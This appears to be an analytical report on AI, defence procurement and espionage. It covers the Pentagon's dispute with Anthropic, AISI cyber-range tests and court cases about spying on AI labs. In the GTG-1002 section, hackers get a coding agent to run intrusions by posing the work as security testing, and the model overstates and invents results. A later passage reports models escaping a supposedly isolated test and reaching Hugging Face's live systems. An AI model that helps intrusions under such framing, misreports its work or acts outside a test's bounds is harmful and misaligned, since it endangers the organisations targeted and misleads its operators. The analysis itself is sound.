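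### Google's return to defence work

Google announced its AI centre in Beijing in December 2017, when it was already working on the Pentagon's Project Maven. The project, which began that April, used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage, so that analysts had less video to watch. Many Google employees learned of the contract only in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter to Sundar Pichai arguing that the company should stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would let the contract lapse the following year.

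A week later Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. But he said Google would continue working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Google opened the Beijing centre while it was working on Maven, and left Maven after its staff objected. That sequence fits poorly with Thiel's view of the two decisions as a single choice between two armies. The Pentagon evidently did not need Google for the project, because other contractors continued it after Google left, and the software company Palantir now supplies a successor called the Maven Smart System.

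Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika defended the change in a post arguing that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should cooperate on goals that include national security. Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on the reported condition that Google would keep its technology out of military use.

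In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though it may have spent far less. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to its staff. The platform started with Google's Gemini and later added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Any large employer might buy a general assistant for its staff, so GenAI.mil is better evidence of demand for office software than of a new weapon.

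Staff still protest, but with less effect than in 2018. Google fired about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but the company has since taken on more.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's models went further into military operations. They reached the armed forces largely through Palantir, which had partnered with Anthropic by November 2024. In February 2026, Axios reported that the military had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, during the American intervention in Venezuela.

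By then the company and the Pentagon were arguing about terms. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described much wider limits, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A ban on weapons development would be far harder for an army to plan around than the two exceptions.

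Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. The US government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, although other federal agencies may still buy it. Anthropic also lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

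Hegseth had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She found that the department had acted "based on a desire to make a public example" of the company. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

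ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. Because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the contract allowed. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the legal definition depends on what a supplier does, not why. It said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions, since a designation under this second law does not require a bad motive.

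Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision and supplied the reasons afterwards. On 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities".

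It had used Claude for them earlier in the year. The military relied on Anthropic's models to support its operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. Outsiders can't tell how much the models helped, and Anthropic may not know either. In June, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei about an American strike on a school in Minab, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He said the company did not know whether Claude had played any part.

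The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon values frontier models, since it kept using one in wartime while at odds with its maker. It is also evidence that the Pentagon can do without any particular lab. By September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, and it could stop partly because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold similar ones. But all of these suppliers are American frontier labs, so the episode doesn't show how the Pentagon would manage if it lost them all.

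Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a partial exception. The model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In May, Michael called it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The former officials cite the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos as an example of what could be lost because of the designation.

In a March 2026 court filing for the Pentagon, Michael did cite Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals, including many from China, as a security risk. But the appeals court reportedly based its reasoning on the fear that a supplier might change a product soldiers relied on. That fear is a reason to want firm contracts or a second supplier, and perhaps some public control over the company, but not a reason to exclude foreign researchers. Three months after the designation, the government barred foreigners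 from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. It was treating the company both as a threat to its own military's supplies and as the owner of something too valuable for foreigners to use.

### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run largely by a model

Foreign governments have wanted these models too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, to spy on roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002.

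The hackers wrote software that divided the operation into tasks and passed them to the agent. They falsely presented the work to the model as defensive security testing. The model then surveyed the targets' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved from one machine to the next. It also sorted the stolen data and wrote up what it had done. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

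If that share is right and reflects working time, people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, and one team could attempt five to ten times as many intrusions as before. The gain was probably smaller in practice because, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, the model overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work by hand. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

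Independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source, and thought only the volume of attacks and the way the operators coordinated them were new. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run campaigns observed up to the summer of 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software. The GTG-1002 campaign shows that a state-backed group found a commercial model useful enough to build an operation around it, but not whether the group's own hackers could have reached the same targets without it. The estimate of how much of the work the model did comes from Anthropic, which had the records of its use but also sells the model.

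A ban on foreign employees at Anthropic would have made no difference, because the hackers needed only user access to Claude, as in distillation. They did not steal the model's weights or recruit anyone at the company. Anthropic found the campaign by detecting suspicious use, and better detection might have helped, as might checks on customers.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It does not identify the models or the attackers, so these cases provide little evidence about whether the attacks required a frontier lab's best model.

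### The 32-step simulated attack

Real attacks rarely reveal how often a model fails. Governments can measure this by running the same attack repeatedly on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice and testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the UK government, uses a range called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines on four linked networks, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

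The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the work includes exploring the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and taking programs apart to see how they work. AISI divides the task into 32 steps and records how far each attempt gets. An attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

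The figures below for the two Claude models come from AISI's spring 2026 tests, as summarised in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The other figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

| Model | Weights | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
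|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April. By late July, four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, had also finished it. On this test, Anthropic had a unique ability for less than four months. A secret that lasts only a few months can still matter in a crisis, but the protections that Aschenbrenner and Arnold want would take years to build, so their case has to depend on future models.

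The open-weight results suggest how much a rival would gain by stealing a closed model instead of downloading a free one. Kimi K3, announced in July, got about as far as Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so on this measure the best free model was about five months behind. In its internal evaluations in 2025, AISI estimated the lag on cyber tasks at 6 to 10 months. With only ten attempts, the difference between Kimi K3's one success and Mythos Preview's three could easily be chance, but the difference between Kimi K3 and the strongest American model, which succeeded seven times, probably isn't.

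The gap was wider on a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. UK AISI and CAISI gave the models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The most severe exploits make the target run any code the attacker chooses. The leading American models wrote such exploits for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. So in July 2026, a thief who took the right American weights would have gained an ability that no downloadable model offered.

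Spending more on computing power can make up for part of the difference between models. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each doubling of the computing power used in an attempt adds roughly the same amount of progress. The researchers saw no point at which the gains stopped. A state with plenty of chips could therefore get further with a given model than a criminal gang could. Even so, attempts are cheap. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) estimated that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65.

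The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which are meant to make a model refuse to help with an attack. The scores therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. They better indicate what someone who stole the weights could do, because a thief can run the model without the company's filters and try to train away its refusals. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks despite its own safeguards.

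The Last Ones range has no security staff defending it, attackers face no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route for them to find. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's success only that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks when directed to and given access. The NCSC had observed in March that the models of the time made a lot of noise and were fairly easy to detect.

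### A harder network

AISI has since built a range, Zero Energy, that addresses some of these objections. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, which makes it a closer model of an AI lab than The Last Ones. It has no planted route. The corporate, management and research systems each have their own accounts and permissions, and software on the machines automatically looks for attacks. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps.

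The model starts on a machine connected to the network, with no passwords for anything inside. It has to obtain the administrator's password hash for the research systems, a scrambled form of the password that would give it control of them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, again with their safeguards off, succeeded in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

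Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished 11, with a twelfth cut short by a technical fault. Twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if the true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while one by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses and ran experiments to work out how unfamiliar services behaved, and they built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

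This result weakens the reassuring claim that AI only exploits careless mistakes. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote earlier in the year that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". Zero Energy was a carefully secured network and may have been better protected than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

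The simulated network was still an easier target than AISI intended, because a mistake in a router's setup let the models pass off their connections as internal and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. No human team was watching for intruders. AISI's blog, as quoted by The Jakarta Post, calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and the models might well do better with a larger budget or a skilled human partner. But because of the router mistake, the result is not a floor for how they would do on the network AISI meant to build.

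Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. The absence of defenders matters most for military use, because an enemy would fight back. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study comparing AI agents with human hackers, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that useful tests now need people who can detect and counter the attack. They acknowledge that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

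In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its strongest models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards and believed that the test was cut off from outside networks. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to contain the test, and they object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue". The break-in is stronger evidence than any cyber range test that the models' skills work outside a simulation, but a single case gives no success rate, and the target was a technology company rather than a military.

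## What court cases and disclosed incidents show about spying on AI labs

Public evidence on Thiel's question about spies comes mainly from the cases of Linwei Ding, who worked for Google, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, who worked for OpenAI. A hacker also stole internal discussions from OpenAI in 2023, and American labs accuse Chinese companies of copying their models through customer accounts. No one has proved in court that a foreign state gave the orders in any of these cases.

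### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding (not the scholar Jeffrey Ding) joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. He had moved from China to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, and became a permanent resident in 2021. He began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 by 2 May 2023, according to the indictment as summarised in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

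He pasted material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google's software for detecting data leaving the network did not catch the PDFs.

The files Ding took described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The list in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* does not include model weights. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, argued that a rival can use stolen AI code quickly but still needs the means to build the hardware to use stolen chip designs. By that reasoning, much of what Ding took would have been slower to use because it concerned hardware.

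About three weeks after the first upload, Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered him the post of chief technology officer. He spent five months in China that winter helping it raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and in November he pitched it in Beijing at an event that The Wire China (2026) describes as the highlight of a prestigious investment firm's start-up camp. A Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

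The pitch helped expose Ding. According to the indictment, Google noticed a separate upload in early December 2023 and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, but he resigned later that month. Google then learned of his appearance in Beijing, searched his network history and found the uploads that had begun 19 months earlier. It also discovered that a colleague had been scanning his badge at the door, so that he seemed to be at the office while he was in China.

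Prosecutors charged the Google engineer with both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years per count and requires proof that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years per count and requires proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning a company's staff rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

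For the espionage counts, prosecutors relied on Ding's dealings with the Chinese state. He had cited China's national AI policies to investors. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to work with two state-controlled entities on a supercomputer and custom chips.

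In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding or grant a new trial, but put off deciding whether the government had proved an intent to benefit China's government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he threw out the seven espionage convictions and let the seven theft convictions stand, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His ruling depended on what Ding knew or intended while copying the files, between May 2022 and April 2023, months before the application to the talent programme.

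On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

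In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The State Department did not have to prove anything to a jury, so the sanctions do not restore the finding that the judge removed. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

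The courts have therefore established that an engineer stole Google's secrets and tried to build a business in China on them, but not that he did it for the Chinese government. Later accounts obscure this distinction. In October, for example, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint described him as convicted of stealing the information and "giving the material to China".

The distinction may matter less for American security than it does in law. If Zhisuan had built its supercomputer, the Chinese army could have rented time on it, whoever thought of the theft. But the defence says the company is defunct, and prosecutors described a plan to copy Google's system rather than a working copy. The distinction matters more when choosing security measures. Counter-intelligence officers look for contacts with foreign agents, and they might have found none in 2022. Tighter limits on which files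 an engineer could copy, or a check on his outside jobs, would have worked against Ding whatever his motive.

Proving a link to a state can take many years, even when the defendant is state-owned. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case, unrelated to AI, against the state-owned Chinese company Pangang Group and three subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). The department cannot bring the same charges again.

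### The hacker in OpenAI's internal messages

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing anonymous sources.

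OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Outsiders cannot check that belief. The company did not ask a government agency for help, though one might have been able to compare the intrusion with the methods of known foreign groups.

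It is also hard to say how much the hacker gained, because nobody has published what the forum contained. Researchers' conversations are a likely place to find algorithmic secrets, including which ideas failed, which published papers seldom mention. But a forum can also be full of gossip and half-formed plans.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI after the intrusion, wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to keep China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He has said the memo was part of the reason, but the company denies this and disputes his description of its security. When he later wrote essays on locking down the labs, he had seen a lab's defences from the inside, but he was also in a quarrel with OpenAI.

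### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. Leaders held meetings and briefed government officials in the room, which only executives and their assistants could book. The device was a circuit board with a microphone and a camera sensor, a model that sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' description of the criminal complaint in *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

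OpenAI's investigation led to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer whom the company had hired in July 2025. He had studied at MIT and Berkeley and worked for five years at Meta. No camera filmed anyone installing the recorder, so the case rests on other evidence:

- A chatbot account linked to his wife had asked how to build a continuous audio recorder, connect it to Wi-Fi and encrypt its memory card.
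- Prompts from the same account on 27 and 28 September included the unique network address of the recorder, according to the Justice Department's statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026).
- Alfozan had asked a workplace tool where the company's leaders and outside partners held meetings.
- Cameras elsewhere in the building filmed him near the room, which he had no authority to enter. After OpenAI put a camera inside, it filmed a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television.

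The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with economic espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. His lawyer at the time, William Pernik, stressed this, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked people not to make assumptions based on his client's nationality. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

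OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Its investigators recovered no files from the recorder's memory card.

Senior officials went beyond the charge when they discussed the arrest. FBI director Kash Patel said the bureau considered protecting American AI one of its highest counter-intelligence priorities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why winning the AI race was a matter of national security. Clayton later told CNBC that both commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" and cited the bugging case, but Asianet Newsable pointed out that he did not say a state was behind it.

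Prosecutors brought up Saudi Arabia mainly as a reason to refuse bail. They cited Alfozan's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also claimed the Saudi government had booked one-way flights for him, his wife and their son for 12 October, and that a Saudi military official booked another flight when the first fell through. Pernik said his client had booked the trip before any of this. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay his whole bond. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would hold at $10 million and compared it to a blank cheque, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On 19 October he kept Alfozan in custody.

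The Saudi government booked Alfozan's flights, and its consulate offered to pay any bond. This shows a strong interest in him, but not that the government sent him to bug a room. Saudi consulates have paid bail for citizens accused of ordinary crimes, including a student in Oregon who fled in 2017 before his trial over a fatal road collision. The consulate's offer was therefore a better reason to fear that Alfozan would flee than to believe he was a spy.

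In November, prosecutors told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. They alleged that he had uploaded some to the storage service Dropbox and used AI to make transcripts, which he sorted by date and renamed by content, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Since the Justice Department believes the recorder went into the room on about 28 September, at least some of these recordings must have come from somewhere else. He may have recorded meetings he attended, which federal law generally allows, or there may have been other hidden devices.

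Yet in the same month prosecutors conceded that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or another government's agent. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At that hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This is compatible with prosecutors knowing of no evidence of theft, since an employee can hold confidential material without having stolen it, and a theft charge would require proof that he meant to benefit someone else.

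Alfozan has to wear an ankle monitor, keep a curfew and stay in northern California. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. His lawyer David Rizk expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory".

Mint reported that after the arrest Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, warned on Fox News that foreign nationals working at AI companies could expose sensitive information. Alfozan became a permanent resident in 2020 and Ding in 2021, both before the conduct at issue, so US export law did not count either as a foreign person. A rule barring foreign persons from a lab's technology would not have excluded them.

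American prosecutors have previously proved that a foreign state directed an insider at a technology company. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen and former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. He had received hundreds of thousands of dollars for passing on private information about users connected with critics of the kingdom, and was sentenced to 42 months in prison. The payments gave the jury evidence linking him to the Saudi state, and no comparable evidence against Alfozan has become public.

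### The allegation about Nvidia's chief executive

The most prominent espionage allegation of 2026 concerns a chip maker rather than an AI lab. In October, The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, the dominant producer of AI chips, had a close relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. It also reported that American intelligence agencies had determined that she was passing information to Beijing. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November.

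Nobody has proved this in public. On the day of the resignation, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy. According to Associated Press text in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), Singapore had questioned her and withheld her passport in 2025, then found insufficient evidence of a crime. China denies trying to ensnare Huang. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that its secrets or national security had suffered. Huang's resignation is not an admission either. The Tribune's *Scandal-hit Jensen Huang quits as Nvidia CEO* notes that press reports on the eve of the resignation described a second relationship, with an employee who reported to him. A board might have acted on that alone.

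The suspected harm also differs from research theft. Jensen Huang had lobbied President Trump to loosen limits on chip sales to China, and NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that nobody knows whether Alice Huang influenced him. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls, which the company denies. If Megaspeed did send chips to Chinese firms, those firms gained computing power they could use with or without an American lab's secrets. This would not show that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, since smugglers can act for profit.

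### Copying models through customer accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It claimed they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the labs bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of other customers to make them harder to spot. Anthropic said it identified the labs from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other companies.

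The number of exchanges is easier to judge against how many a copier needs, and DeepSeek provided a useful comparison when it published its reasoning model R1 in 2025. Its researchers trained several smaller models on about 800,000 selected examples, most written by R1, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Skills sought, according to Anthropic | Compared with 800,000 examples |
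|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers | About a fifth |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding and using tools | About 4 times |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using tools | About 16 times |

If Anthropic's counts are right, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected enough answers to noticeably improve a model, at least where the answers were good. The case against DeepSeek is weaker because its count was only 150,000 prompts, and a lab could send a fair share of those while thoroughly testing Claude against its own models. Even the larger counts don't measure how much of a finished model's ability came from Claude, because the accused labs also had their own data and methods. Anthropic competes with these labs and has not released the records outsiders would need to check its counts.

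The three labs did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the accusation. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge about OpenAI's models in 2025. It told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but conceded that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI. This is a partial defence at best because it does not cover Claude or anything that happened later.

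American officials have gone further than Anthropic by blaming China as a whole. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese AI companies found guilty of theft by distillation. It had not punished any by November, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The FBI has also accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. A US government website nevertheless used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

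By Anthropic's account, the labs bought their access, so none of this required a spy. A company can look for many accounts that ask similar questions, but honest customers also send many prompts, and resellers can spread requests across more accounts.

### What anyone has shown about foreign states

The Twitter case appears in the table for comparison, although it had nothing to do with AI.

| Case | What left or may have left | Position by early December 2026 | Direction by a foreign state |
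|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Designs and software for AI data centres | Convicted of theft, appealing | Benefit to China's government alleged, but the judge found insufficient evidence |
| OpenAI intrusion, 2023 | Employees' discussions of the technology | No charge reported | Not alleged; OpenAI believed the hacker acted privately |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Recordings of meetings | Awaiting trial, pleads not guilty | Not charged; prosecutors allege Saudi contacts |
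| Alice Huang and Nvidia | Unclear; possibly information or influence over chip sales | Investigations continue | Alleged, not proved |
| Distillation of Claude | Model outputs | No sanctions on the accused labs | Officials blame China; Anthropic named companies |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Users' private data | Convicted in 2022 | Proved |

### Why caught cases cannot give a rate

These cases are not enough to reliably estimate how many spies the labs employ. Randy Watt, who runs a consultancy that assesses threats to companies, told the Wall Street Journal, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." That would mean companies catch about one spy in seven, but Watt gave no data for it, and it is unclear where he could have found any.

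The number of cases the public hears about depends on three things that nobody knows:

Known cases = actual spies × share caught × share made public

Estimating the total number of spies from known cases requires knowing what share of spies companies catch and what share of those cases become public. If there are two known cases, companies catch half of all spies, and 80 per cent of those cases become public, the true number is about five. If companies catch only a tenth of spies, and only a fifth of those cases become public, it is about a hundred. Both sets of rates are invented, and the public record doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Google missed Ding's uploads for a year, while OpenAI found the recorder about two days after someone planted it. OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion quiet for more than a year. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios in 2024 that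 insider theft is hard to catch without constantly watching employees.

Even the number of known cases is uncertain. Ding is a thief, but no court has found him to be a spy, and Alfozan has not stood trial. None of these cases proves that a state spy worked at a frontier lab, though the labs may still have some. If 50 spies each had an independent 2 per cent chance of public exposure, there would be a 36 per cent chance that the public never heard of any of them.

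Counts for the whole economy vary just as much with what people count. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, has recorded 224 instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, according to CBN's *Nvidia CEO Resigns as Spying Scandal Shows China Intends to Win*. That is about nine a year. The FBI figure that Arnold cited, a new case every 12 hours, is about 730 a year. An opened case may turn up no spying, and a public list omits incidents that stay secret, so neither number measures how much spying there is.

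The people who get caught are also unlikely to be typical. Ding advertised his link to Google's technology to investors, and whoever planted the recorder at OpenAI used a cheap device that security staff could find behind a television. A trained agent who memorised a few research results each month would leave much less to find. Labs that design their defences around the known cases may only get better at catching careless thieves.

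The cases also cannot show whether foreigners are more likely to steal. The Wall Street Journal reports that the leading companies employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. If Chinese citizens made up a third of a lab's researchers and nationality had no effect on honesty, they would still make up about a third of its thieves. Investigators will also find more offenders among the nationalities they watch more closely. To measure any difference, a researcher would need to know how many people of each nationality worked at the labs, what they had access to and how closely their employers watched them.

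A law requiring labs to report thefts confidentially to the government would improve the count, but only of thefts the labs had noticed. To learn something about the thefts it misses, a lab could ask trusted employees to try to take marked files, then record how many attempts its security staff caught. This would give a detection rate for the methods tested, though not for others.

### The charge against DeepMind

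None of these cases supports Thiel's suggestion that foreign intelligence services had infiltrated DeepMind by 2019, and no publicly known prosecution or official finding has identified a foreign agent there. The Ding case comes closest because it involves DeepMind's sister company. But Ding worked on Google's data centres, began copying files almost three years after Thiel's speech, and has not been shown to have worked for Chinese intelligence. His theft does show that Thiel was right that an insider could take valuable AI secrets from Google without the company noticing.

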